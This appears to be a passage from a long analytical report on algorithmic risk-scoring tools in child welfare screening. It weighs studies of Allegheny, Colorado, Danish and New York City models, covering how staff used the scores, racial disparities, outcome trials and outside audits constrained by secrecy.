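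Kawakami and colleagues interviewed and observed workers for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. The workers relied on details of the allegation and the family's situation that the model did not receive. They also knew that the model predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years, while they wanted to know whether the child was safe now.

A smaller racial gap does not prove that decisions improved, because staff could have narrowed it either by recognising inflated scores for Black families or by dismissing accurate ones. A disagreement rate of one in three shows that the tool had not taken over the decision, but not how often staff were right to disagree.

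### How a screening team talks about a score

Interviews rely on what workers remember and choose to report. Wildeman and three co-authors, none of whom helped develop the tool, instead used transcripts of 41 screening meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. The teams discussed 207 reports, spending about 12 minutes on each. The county had randomly assigned some teams to see a score after reaching their initial decision.

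The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In one, a team had decided to screen out an allegation of physical abuse, but after seeing a score of 16 they reconsidered some cuts that might have come from scratching. In the other, an allegation of sexual abuse involved a child who already had another report open. After seeing a score of 20, the team proposed a joint investigation to the colleagues handling that report.

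A regression found no significant association between scores and decisions, but the sample was too small to rule one out. The odds of an investigation for a family with a score of 20 could have been anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.8 times the odds for a family with a score of 10 (95 percent confidence interval).

Staff paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly disregarded the rest. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the removal rate for each score, which staff could have used to see what a 12 meant, but nobody in the transcripts discussed those rates.

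When workers disagreed with a score, they explained the difference by what they believed the tool had counted, and some of those beliefs were wrong. For example, they expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, but this tool did not use them. A worker who discounted a high score because of a parent's old conviction would therefore be adjusting for a factor the score did not include.

The researchers never saw a worker question or criticise a score that matched the team's assessment. If a team's first impression is mistaken, a wrong score that agrees with it is likely to go unchallenged and may make the team more confident. Showing the score after the discussion gives no protection in such a case.

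These meetings took place soon after the tool was introduced, and the participants knew researchers were recording them. The transcripts also don't show whether the teams were right to disagree with the scores. One team screened out a neglect report despite a score of 19, partly because the child had soap and wasn't malnourished. The team may have sensibly corrected the score, or it may have missed a case of neglect.

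### A county where the score was available only in the morning

Haim and Vaithianathan looked for effects on a larger scale, in an unnamed western US county. The county's tool closely resembles the AFST, which was built by a team that Vaithianathan led. It uses 460 fields to estimate the risk of removal within two years, but none of them come from the current report. After the tool launched on 16 December 2021, screening teams could see scores in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones because of a technical limitation.

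The full data set contains about 130,000 records from October 2020 to September 2023, each pairing a child with a report. The main regressions use 6,845 of them. In these regressions, using the tool was associated with screen-in rates 9 to 14 percentage points lower for the low-risk category, depending on which other factors the researchers adjusted for. Rates fell similarly for the medium category and changed little for the high and very high categories. The effects faded over time even though staff consulted the tool more often.

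A comparison of mornings with afternoons is persuasive only if the sessions were otherwise alike. Medical staff, schools and other callers accounted for different shares of the reports, and teams screened in 48 percent of children in the morning and 37 percent in the afternoon. The usual remedy is a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts any gap that existed before the tool:

effect = (morning − afternoon, after launch) − (morning − afternoon, before launch)

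The paper's abstract describes this design, but according to its discussion of limitations, the researchers could not use it because unreliable timestamps kept them from separating morning and afternoon sessions before the launch. Morning teams may always have treated low-risk reports differently.

The results for later outcomes also conflict. In one analysis, tool use was associated with a 3.2-percentage-point fall in the share of children whom callers reported again within 720 days. In another comparison, callers reported 56 percent of children again when staff had used the tool and 51 percent when staff had not. The study is therefore weak evidence that the tool changed decisions, and even weaker evidence that children benefited.

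One of its tests is more informative about wrong scores. The display coloured each risk category, and Haim and Vaithianathan compared children whose predicted probabilities fell just below a category boundary with children just above it. Crossing from orange (high risk) to red (very high risk) raised the chance of an investigation, but most of the other boundaries made no difference. Two families with almost the same predicted risk could therefore get different decisions because of the colour, so a small error near the orange-red boundary could change the decision.

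### A randomised trial in Colorado

A change in staff decisions doesn't show whether children were better off. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested whether they were in a trial in one of Colorado's largest counties. The trial ran from 1 November 2020 to 29 March 2022 and included 4,681 children on 2,832 reports. The software randomly assigned each household to have its scores shown to the screening team or hidden, and a household kept its assignment if someone reported it again.

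An earlier trial in Douglas County assigned teams instead, so a family could have a score on one report and none on the next. Grimon and Mills attribute the trial's lack of power to detect effects on children partly to that choice and partly to the pandemic.

The Colorado tool gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal within two years. Teams of about five people looked at the score after hearing the full allegation and could disregard it without giving a reason. Their notes recorded a score in at least 73 percent of the cases where one was available. Vaithianathan's research centre built the tool and supplied the scores and random assignments, and the trial is part of a research programme she leads with Putnam-Hornstein. Neither is an author, and a Princeton University centre funded the work.

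The researchers linked the children to statewide hospital records and counted visits that began more than 30 days after the report. The table shows their estimates converted to visits per 100 children. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect.

| Type of hospital visit | Without the tool | Change with the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admission | 54.3 | −6.9 | 0.11 |
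| Injury | 16.6 | −3.4 | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 13.7 | −1.6 | 0.34 |
| Substance exposure | 7.9 | −3.4 | 0.06 |
| Intentional injury, including self-harm | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.14 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.59 |

The estimates for all six measures point towards less harm, but none is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Injury visits fell by 21 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 7 fewer visits per 100 children to a slight increase. An index combining the six measures fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), but Grimon and Mills had specified only the measures in advance, not the index. A simple count of visits in any of these categories fell by 13 percent (p = 0.10).

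The largest effect was among the children with the most hospital visits. About 15 in 1,000 children in the group without the tool were in the top 1 percent of the index, compared with about 6 in 1,000 in the group with it. The researchers had not planned this test either.

### How scores could help without staff following them

The trial's most puzzling result is that families with high scores were no more likely to be investigated when staff could see the score, and the total number of investigations didn't change. If the tool helped, staff must have chosen different families to investigate for reasons other than how high the score was.

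Grimon and Mills suggest that a quick summary of a family's history left teams more time for the current allegation. Their evidence comes from meeting notes and later outcomes:

- Notes mentioned siblings or custody more often, by 4.1 percentage points, and used more words about timing and change, by 4.3 points.
- Children whom teams screened out with the tool later had a lower harm index than those screened out without it, by 0.06 standard deviations.
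- Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of screened-in children, compared with 6 percent without the tool.
- The reduction in harm came almost entirely from complicated reports, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

The injury finding is useful because it comes from caseworkers' records instead of the hospital data. The comparison of screened-out children is less conclusive, since chance alone could produce it about 7 percent of the time. Because decisions did not follow the scores more closely, there is a serious possibility that the results of the trial as a whole are due to chance.

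Grimon and Mills also disclose two corrections made between drafts. An earlier version reported a highly significant joint result for reductions in disparities, but the statistical command behind it did not work as they had intended. The corrected estimates still suggest smaller gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income, but these could be due to chance. They also removed 544 children whose teams never consulted the tool, which eliminated a small change in how closely screening decisions followed the scores. A replication in another county would be more informative than further analysis of the same children.

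The trial found no significant effect on removals, but it was too small to rule out a change. It had only about a 20 percent chance of detecting a 15 percent change.

### What changed in Allegheny County

The AFST was not randomly assigned to families, so its effects have to be estimated from comparisons over time. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) of Stanford University evaluated those effects in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*. They counted a screen-in as accurate if the investigation led to further action, and a screen-out as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months.

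In De-Arteaga and colleagues' data, the share of investigations after which the agency neither opened a case nor connected the family to an existing one fell from 63 to 56 percent. That is consistent with screeners choosing better which reports to investigate, though changes in how investigators decided could also have contributed. The measure for screened-out children relies on new reports, which are only weakly tied to harm.

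Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports no evidence that the tool made screening more consistent, although greater consistency is one of the main arguments for these tools. The test used 11 screeners who had handled many reports both before and after the launch, too few to detect a modest change. The summary also reports a smaller gap between Black and White children in case openings, because the county opened more cases for White children.

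Rittenhouse and colleagues examined that gap in more detail in a study published in the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management* in July 2026. Two of the three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, helped develop the AFST. The study used difference-in-differences and triple-difference designs. A triple difference also subtracts the change in a group that the tool should not have affected, which helps remove the effects of other events from the same period.

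The 2023 draft reported that the tool reduced racial disparities in screening, case opening and removal. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* gives estimates that probably come from this research. The gap in investigation rates for the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points, and the gap in removal after a screen-in fell from 4.3 to 1.2. The county adds that the size and precision of the reduction varied across scores.

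This is consistent with the Carnegie Mellon finding because the two studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues found that staff using the tool produced a smaller gap than the tool would have alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared staff decisions before and after the tool was introduced, and found that it reduced the gap. The staff and the tool may each have limited the disparities the other would have produced alone.

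Evidence from elsewhere is similar but less certain. In the Colorado trial, when staff had no tool, Black children with below-median scores were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other low-scoring children. The gap largely disappeared when staff had the tool. But the trial included only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in one of the groups compared. In the 121 counties that Eiermann studied, the fall in confirmed maltreatment was concentrated among Black and Hispanic children and children at relatively low risk.

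These gaps don't measure safety. A county can close one by investigating fewer Black families, more White families, or both, and whether that helps depends on what was happening in those homes. If the old gap came from needless investigations of Black families, opening more cases for White families equalises the numbers without reducing those investigations. If White children had been missing out on help, as the hospital study suggested they might have been, opening more cases for them could be an improvement.

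### Los Angeles and the use of scores after screening

Los Angeles County's risk stratification pilot applies a model after the hotline has sent a report for investigation. It identifies families with high predicted risk so that supervisors can give those investigations extra attention. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop it. Rapid Safety Feedback had a similar purpose, and the 2022 evaluation found no reduction in repeat maltreatment.

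The pilot's effects would be hard to isolate because it began in only three offices. If outcomes improved there, a new manager or a fall in caseloads at one office could explain much of the difference. A county could learn more by randomly assigning the extra reviews among families near the cut-off, as long as every family still received the ordinary investigation.

### Whether staff should follow the score more closely

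Studies of two very similar tools lead to opposite advice. Haim and Vaithianathan find that scores predicted removal better than screeners' decisions did, and suggest that agencies consider screening in high-scoring referrals by default unless the team gives reasons not to. Allegheny already has a similar default. Grimon and Mills estimate what would have happened in Colorado if high scores had required an investigation, and conclude that staff with discretion probably did better than the algorithm would have alone.

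Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different outcomes. Haim and Vaithianathan judge decisions by removal, the event the county's model was trained to predict, while Grimon and Mills use hospital records. Grimon and Mills also had to estimate how an algorithm acting alone would perform, since no group in their trial had decisions made that way.

The Colorado results therefore don't establish that Allegheny's protocols help children. Colorado's teams could see the score, discuss it and depart from it freely. Under Allegheny's high-risk protocol, a supervisor sees no number and has to justify a screen-out in writing. The Colorado score also leaves out the current allegation, so the call gave teams largely separate information. Version 2 of the AFST includes the type of allegation, so in Allegheny the score and the call overlap.

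### Better on average, wrong for a few

Even a tool that reduces harm overall can increase it for a small group. Suppose that 1 percent of the children in the Colorado trial came from families whose records were badly misleading. If seeing the score raised injury visits by 20 per 100 in that group and lowered them by 3.6 per 100 among everyone else, the average would still fall by

0.99 × 3.6 − 0.01 × 20 ≈ 3.4 visits per 100 children

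The trial reported that reduction. The misled group would contain about 47 children, roughly half of them screened with the tool, and nobody could identify them without a record of what made their families unusual.

Whether staff protect such families depends on what they can find out. When the AFST's queries returned false zeros, staff could look up the true figures in the data system. In Colorado, the score left out the caller's allegation, but the team had just heard it read aloud. The Hackneys' account of their baby's refusal to take a new formula was in neither the data system nor the caller's allegation when the hotline decided what to do. The favourable findings about human judgment come from situations where staff already had the missing information or could look it up.

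The difference can be large. In the hypothetical shortage, 400 families have scores that are too high because they could not find formula. If screeners ask about formula in a quarter of these cases, and half of the callers they ask know the answer, staff learn that 50 of the families could not find it. Even if they correct all 50 scores, 350 remain wrong.

Human review also adds less protection when the call and the records mislead in the same direction. Suppose staff working alone would misjudge one family in five, and the score also misjudges one in five. Both would be wrong for only 4 percent of families if their errors were independent, but for as many as 20 percent if they tended to misjudge the same families. The Douglas County transcripts suggest that nobody would question a score that agreed with a misleading call.

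Parents are the most likely to know what is missing, but they aren't part of the hotline's discussion. They can't dispute the score afterwards either, because Allegheny doesn't let families know their scores, according to an Associated Press report published by the Pulitzer Center. The investigator who meets them may learn about the formula and close the case, but she doesn't see the score, so she can't tell the hotline it was wrong.

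## What outside audits found and what secrecy kept them from testing

Parents who never learn their score can't point out that it is wrong, so it is largely up to outsiders to find such errors. Since 2023, outsiders have published four examinations of child welfare tools: one of the AFST, one of a Danish tool and two that cover New York City's. In each case, how much they could test depended on what the agency or the developers shared.

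### Three kinds of opacity

Critics often call these tools opaque, but the word covers three problems, and each has its own remedy.

In Allegheny County, neither families nor their lawyers can see the families' scores, so the lawyers can't challenge a score in court as they could a caseworker's statement. WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*, an Associated Press report from April 2022, describes how Robin Frank, the Pittsburgh lawyer who represented Andrew Hackney, worries that she is fighting something she can't see.

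Staff cannot always explain the tool they use. An Associated Press investigation by Ho and Burke reported that an official in Larimer County, Colorado, did not know which variables the county's tool used. Allegheny's call screeners have a milder version of this problem, since they see the score but not the values of the fields that produced it.

Outside examiners can also lack the weights or the data. Having all the weights in Allegheny's model would not let them calculate Larimer scores, because Larimer's model has its own.

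Solving one of these problems may not solve the others. A county could tell every parent the score even if no one on its staff can explain it. The formula for Denmark's tool fit on half a page, but the developers declined to show outsiders their accuracy tests.

### What the developers publish and what an auditor needs

The AFST's developers say that their work is transparent and that they make their models public, according to an Associated Press summary carried by Beaver County Radio. This claim has some basis. Allegheny County has published long methodology documents and the list of fields in version 2, and it provides the weights on request. Few makers of commercial risk scores disclose as much, but whether the county's disclosure is enough depends on what an auditor wants to test.

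| What the auditor has | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| A list of fields and a description of the method | Objecting to a field, without knowing how much it matters |
| Weights, rules for missing data and score cut-offs | Scoring invented families and changing one fact at a time |
| Past records with outcomes | Checking the AUC, comparing groups, refitting the model without certain fields |
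| Scores shown since launch, with later outcomes | Checking accuracy in later years |
| Families' own accounts, linked to their scores | Finding scores that are wrong because the records mislead |

An auditor who has only the published fields and methods can do only what the first row of the table describes. Agencies have a good reason to guard the records, which describe abused children, but removing names and other identifiers reduces the risk to their privacy. A tool's weights don't describe any individual family, so privacy is a poor reason to withhold them.

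### The ACLU's study of the AFST

In 2023, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a team of statisticians, published *The Devil is in the Details*, a study of the AFST. The ACLU is an advocacy organisation, and the study questions whether agencies should use such tools at all, but its numbers come from the county's own data and weights.

The county supplied de-identified records of reports from 2010 to 2014, with roughly 800 variables, and the weights for versions 1 and 2. It also supplied three months of live data from early 2021 and the weights in use that July. Most of the researchers' results concern the July 2021 model, a slight update of version 2 that they call V2.1. By early 2023 the county had replaced it with V3. The researchers received information about V3's weights but no data to test it on.

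These labels don't match the county's 2024 summary, which lists every score since July 2019 as V3. If the ACLU's account is right, the county switched models sometime between July 2021 and early 2023, and either model could have scored the Hackneys' daughter in November 2021.

The study examines the rule that applies the highest score in a household to everyone in it. In the researchers' example, the caller is worried about a five-year-old who scores 5, but the household falls under the high-risk protocol because a 15-year-old sibling scores 18.

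When each child was scored separately, Black and non-Black families were about equally likely to get each score except 1 and 20. Under the household protocol, 33 percent of Black households (those with at least one person listed as Black in the records) counted as high risk, compared with 20 percent of other households. Household size doesn't explain the gap, because Black households also scored higher on average than non-Black households with the same number of children.

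This is good evidence that the display affects who gets the label, but it doesn't settle whether the labels were wrong. By the tool's own standard, part of the gap would be justified if removals were also more common among Black households. Taking the highest score makes some sense for deciding whether to visit a home, since one child in danger is reason enough to go. The study's stronger objection is that the developers generally reported accuracy for individual children, while screeners get one result per household. When the researchers measured accuracy by household, the AUC was sometimes lower and the false positive rate higher.

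They also calculated a cross-AUC, which compares children from different groups:

cross-AUC = P(score of a removed child in group A > score of a child in group B who was not removed)

An ordinary AUC for Black children compares them only with one another, but a hotline ranks all children together. The cross-AUC, which compares children across groups, was significantly worse for Black children. That can happen when Black children who stay at home score above non-Black children whom a judge later removes. This result doesn't contradict the earlier finding that a score of 20 overstated White children's risk relative to Black children's. If removal rates differ between groups, an imperfect score generally can't correspond to the same risk in each group and also produce false alarms at the same rate.

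### Records that never expire

The AFST has fields that record whether someone in the household has ever been in the county jail or on juvenile probation. Version 1 also had fields for whether they had ever been eligible for various public benefits. A parent can't change the answer by staying out of trouble for 20 years. Such fields also mark Black households more often:

| Anyone on the report has ever been | Black households | Non-Black households |
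|---|---|---|
| On juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| In the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Eligible for public benefits | 97% | 80% |

The benefits row doesn't describe V2.1, which no longer used those fields.

When the researchers refitted the model without the permanent fields, the AUC, the accuracy measure that had guided the developers, fell from 0.739 to 0.737. Dropping the juvenile probation data had the same effect on the AUC, and the share of families with a probation record who were labelled high risk fell by over 10 percent. The ACLU concludes that keeping such fields is a policy choice, because removing them barely changes the AUC.

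That conclusion is mostly right, but a change of 0.002 is weaker evidence than it looks. AUC barely changes when a model misjudges a small group, as the invented example of the 30 babies showed, so it can't rule out that a field matters a good deal for a few children. The remaining fields can also contain much of the same information as the dropped ones. A better test would compare the two models' errors among the families whose scores changed.

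The refitting also gave outsiders a rare check on the tool's accuracy. The baseline of 0.739 is slightly below the 0.76 the developers reported for version 2, possibly because the records had changed a little in the meantime.

### Disability and behavioural health

V2.1 used three behavioural health fields: whether the child named as the victim had any history in the county's database, whether the alleged perpetrator had any, and how many days had passed since a parent last used such services. Only the third reflects how long ago the services were used. The database covers public services, so therapy that a parent pays for privately probably does not appear in it.

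The researchers looked for people whose values matched in every field the model used except the alleged perpetrator's behavioural health history. They found several matches, in both the old data and the live data from 2021. The people with such a history scored 0 to 3 points higher.

A single weight can affect children's scores differently because the final score is a rank. The field adds the same amount to any child's weighted sum z. That amount raises the score by several points where many children have nearly the same sum, because it lifts the child past many of them, but it may not move the child into the next band where the sums are far apart.

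A three-point difference can raise a score from 15 to 18, which triggers the high-risk protocol, but the study doesn't report how many families crossed that threshold. HRDAG (2023) describes a concern that the tool was "forever flagging" parents with disabilities and leading to the removal of their children. The matched comparison supports the concern about flagging for people with a recorded behavioural health history, but it provides no evidence about removals.

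Behavioural health records are also an imprecise measure of disability. They may miss an intellectual disability or the effects of a stroke if the parent never used the county's services. Other fields can be proxies for disability, such as eligibility for Supplemental Security Income, which V1 used. The ACLU reports that V3, like V1, includes specific behavioural and mental health diagnoses, so the ACLU's results for V2.1 may understate the role of disability in V3. Nobody outside the county has published a test of this.

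The researchers asked the county for comment on 23 January and 22 February 2023 and had received none when they published. Mark Bertolet, a county spokesman, did not answer the Associated Press's detailed questions about the ACLU's criticisms either. The June 2023 draft by Rittenhouse and colleagues found smaller racial gaps after the tool's launch, but it doesn't answer those criticisms because it measured what staff did with the scores. A tool can narrow racial gaps and still add points for a parent's therapy.

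### The Justice Department's inquiry

In autumn 2022, the US Justice Department received several civil rights complaints about the AFST. By January 2023 its civil rights lawyers were examining whether the tool discriminates against families with disabilities, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2023). The department declined to comment, and Bertolet said the county does not discuss legal matters.

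Neither the department nor the county appears to have announced an outcome. When The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, mentioned the inquiry in May 2025, it reported nothing beyond what had become known in 2023. The department may have closed the inquiry without a finding or may still be pursuing it. The inquiry shows that the department considered the complaints serious enough to examine, but it does not establish that the tool broke the law.

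### A Danish formula that raised scores with age

*Failing Our Youngest* (Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara, 2024) audited Decision Support, a tool that a Danish research team modeled on the AFST. Social workers in Denmark have 24 hours to make an initial assessment of each notification of concern about a child. The municipalities of Silkeborg and Hjørring tried the tool on 208 cases between November 2018 and February 2019.

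The auditors obtained the formula and part of the documentation through a freedom of information request. The lead developer described the training steps by email, but the team declined to share its code or its accuracy results. Without the training records, the auditors could study how the formula scored invented children but not how often its predictions about real children were correct.

The developers had fitted the model to about 120,000 notifications from 2014 and 2015. The target outcome was any of three events within 180 days:

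- a placement outside the home
- a new notification about abuse, a crime by the child or a parent's substance abuse
- a preventive measure, a legal category that runs from foster care to a place in a youth club

The auditors could not find out which preventive measures counted toward the outcome the tool predicted. If a place at a youth club counted, the tool was partly predicting who would receive ordinary help.

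From nearly 300 variables the developers kept nine. With the weights converted to ordinary units, the formula is

r = −0.035 + 0.0112 × age + 0.012 × N₉₀ + 0.033 × N₁₈₀ + 0.060C + 0.148A + 0.102S + 0.065I − 0.001P₁ + 0.028P₅

N₉₀ and N₁₈₀ are the numbers of notifications in the past 90 and 180 days. C, A and S equal 1 if the current notification concerns, respectively, a crime by the child, physical or sexual abuse, or a parent's substance abuse. I is the number of interventions in the past 180 days, and P₁ and P₅ are the numbers of placements in the past one and five years. The tool then converted r into a score from 1 to 10, with a tenth of the predictions at each score.

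Being nine years older raises a child's r about as much as having a parent with substance abuse. The table shows the formula's results for children with no other history and, as the auditors did, includes the current notification in both counts.

| Situation | Newborn | Age 2 | Age 8 | Age 12 | Age 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notification | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| One notification of another kind, such as truancy or neglect | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
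| One about a parent's substance abuse | 6 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| One about physical or sexual abuse | 8 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A newborn whose parents abuse drugs or alcohol gets a score of 6, while a 12-year-old who skips school gets a 7. A baby depends on its parents far more than a teenager does, but the formula adds the same 0.102 for substance abuse at every age. This happens because the formula scores each field separately and adds the results, which also explains the AFST's high score for Cherna's truant.

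The tool runs only after a notification, so it would never have scored a 17-year-old without one, as in the top row. The comparison between reported children is fairer, and a case from the pilot suggests that it may have been even less favourable to babies. The tool gave a two-year-old reported for suspected neglect a score of 1, which the formula can produce at that age only if the counts exclude the current notification. If the software did exclude it, the newborn would have scored 4 and the truant 5.

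The social worker had rated that two-year-old 9 and kept the rating after seeing the tool's score of 1. In another case, the tool gave a 10 to a 16-year-old reported for a crime, and the worker raised the rating from 4 to 8. Workers changed their rating in 21 percent of cases after seeing the score. Neither the parents nor the children learned that the municipality was using the tool.

The strong effect of age may accurately reflect the outcomes in the data, because Danish authorities receive more notifications about older children and place more of them outside the home. A model can predict those events well and still underestimate the danger to babies, who can't report abuse. The auditors couldn't get the records they needed to test this explanation.

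Some of their other criticisms are less convincing. The developers standardised each field, using averages from all the records, before splitting off the test data. Hansen and colleagues warn that leaks of this type can inflate an AUC by as much as 0.35, but here the effect was probably negligible. With 120,000 records, leaving out the test data would have changed the average age by only days, and rescaling a field doesn't alter the predictions of an ordinary linear regression. The leak could have affected only the choice of the nine fields, and only slightly. Putting the same child's notifications in both the training and test data, as Allegheny's developers once did, would be a more serious fault, but the audit doesn't establish whether that happened here.

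The auditors also object that severe notifications are both an input and part of the target outcome. This would be circular if a notification of abuse counted as its own outcome, but then the formula should give such children a value close to 1. The abuse field adds only 0.148, so the outcome was probably a further event. The auditors estimate from national statistics that about 70 percent of the cases had the target outcome. The formula points to about 12 percent, because its constant is 0.1175, and the constant in a linear regression with standardised fields equals the average outcome. Anyone can check points like these once a formula is public, which is a good argument for publishing it.

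These findings all concern the 2018–2019 pilot version. The Danish team has since built a successor with XGBoost and reports an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.75 for a model that preceded the pilot version. It declined to give the auditors details of the new model. Legal experts questioned whether the team could lawfully test it on real cases, and the team paused the next pilot. Ratner and Schrøder (2023) write in *Ethical Plateaus in Danish Child Protection Services* that no Danish attempt to use such models was ever fully implemented.

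### The comptroller's audit of New York City

New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) has used a predictive risk model since 2018. The model is used after the hotline stage to select open investigations for an extra review. In February 2023, State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli published an audit of how four city agencies, including ACS, governed their use of AI from January 2019 to November 2022.

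The auditors asked for policies, inventories and testing records but did not run the model. According to City & State's *State comptroller* (2023), ACS did better than the other three agencies. It was the only one with detailed records of its AI tools, and it had taken steps to address possible bias. None of the four had a formal policy for tracking whether its tools produced the intended results.

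According to Vice, ACS told the auditors that it routinely tested the model for bias. But it could not produce logs of those tests, or say how often it ran them or when it revised the model. It had guidelines, but no evidence that staff had to follow them. When the auditors asked about complaints from the public, ACS replied that "there would be no basis for a complaint" because the model only selects cases for staff to review.

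That answer leaves out that a review prompted by a family's score can lead to more interviews or calls to relatives, even though a person makes every decision. ACS said in its written response that it had addressed the comptroller's concerns or was doing so. It also said that its model identified risk better than experienced caseworkers, with fewer false positives and more equitable results across racial groups. The comptroller's office did not run the model itself to check that comparison.

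DiNapoli's office published a follow-up on 27 August 2026. Smart Cities Dive reported that the city had only partially carried out the three recommendations from 2023 and that its technology office had not finished its procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) adds that the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and no formal process for public concerns. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which is supposed to create one, was due by June 2026, but the city had announced little beyond allocating six positions for it.

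### New York's 279-variable model

The Markup obtained the agency's technical audit of the model through a public records request. *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (The Markup, May 2025) reports that the model used 279 variables and was trained on cases from 2013 and 2014. The variables include the mother's age, the number and ages of siblings, caretakers' physical and mental health, and the length of calls about the child. Race isn't among them, but the agency acknowledges in the audit that variables such as the family's community district may act as partial proxies for it.

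ACS doesn't tell families, their lawyers or its caseworkers when the model flags a case. A family defence lawyer told The Markup that nothing she receives from the agency in these cases suggests that it uses such a tool. Hiding the score from caseworkers keeps it from directly biasing their judgment, but also prevents them from pointing out when it is wrong.

The internal audit found that the model identified past cases that ended in harm better than the agency's earlier selection criteria, such as a child under one year old or a caretaker who abused drugs. It also found that the model's predictions about the hundreds of cases it selects are "more likely to be incorrect than correct", because severe harm is rare. A model can rank cases well and still be wrong about most of the cases it flags, as the Los Angeles figures for AURA showed. The Markup does not report an AUC or the share of flags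 that were right.

ACS spokesperson Marisa Kaufman replied that no predictive tool is entirely free from bias and that the agency's audits compare the model's performance across racial and ethnic groups. She also said that ACS hadn't studied how the extra review affects a case, and that an experiment wasn't feasible. The claim about feasibility is hard to accept, because the agency can review only about 3,000 of its 50,000 investigations a year and could assign some of those reviews at random, as Los Angeles could in its pilot.

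The Markup's description of the training data is out of date. ACS retrained the model in 2025 on investigations between 2012 and 2022, according to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), a yearly filing that city law requires. One reason ACS gives is "data drift", caused partly by changes in policy and practice. The filing doesn't list the new model's variables, so it is unclear whether all 279 remain, and it doesn't give any measure of the model's accuracy.

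It does define the target outcome, which the agency calls severe harm, as a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within 24 months. Vice's 2023 account gave the period as 18 months. This definition can include cases without serious injury, and it leaves out severe harm caused by neglect.

According to the filing, ACS trained the severe harm model on 815,284 observations and tested it on another 205,241 from the same years, so the test can't show how the model performs on later cases. The agency states that for two of its other models it kept each family's records entirely in either the training data or the test data, but it makes no such statement about the severe harm model. If ACS did not take that precaution, the same mistake that inflated the AFST's first results could have inflated these.

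### What each audit tested

The table below compares the four examinations. A score is stable if it changes little when a child's records change slightly or when the model is refitted on slightly different data. The ACLU and the Danish auditors tested part of this by changing one field at a time.

Secrecy only partly explains the three empty columns. The ACLU had live scores from early 2021, but the two-year outcomes for those reports were not complete until early 2023, when the researchers were finishing their paper. A new request to the county could now allow a test on later years. The ACLU also had the records needed to refit the model many times and so measure some of the uncertainty in individual scores, but it was studying policy choices and did not try. The auditors in Denmark and New York lacked the records for either test.

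The main obstacle to testing how the tools handle unusual cases is that families can't see their scores. The invented Danish newborn shows how a formula scores a child too young to have a history, but not whether a real child's score was wrong. To check that, outsiders would have to find families whose records are misleading and learn their scores. Parents could tell them what is misleading in the records, but Allegheny and New York withhold the scores from parents.

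| Audit and version | Ranking accuracy | Group differences | Design choices | Stability | Later years (EMPTY) | Unusual cases (EMPTY) | Uncertainty (EMPTY) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACLU and HRDAG, AFST V2.1 (since replaced) | Yes, on 2010–2014 reports | Yes, race and behavioural health | Yes | Partly | — | — | — |
| Hansen and colleagues, Danish pilot version (since replaced) | — | Age only | Yes | Partly | — | — | — |
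| State Comptroller, New York model before the 2025 retraining | — | Asked for test records only | Governance only | — | — | — | — |
| The Markup, New York model before the 2025 retraining | Agency's own test only | Agency's own review only | Yes, choice of variables | — | — | — | — |
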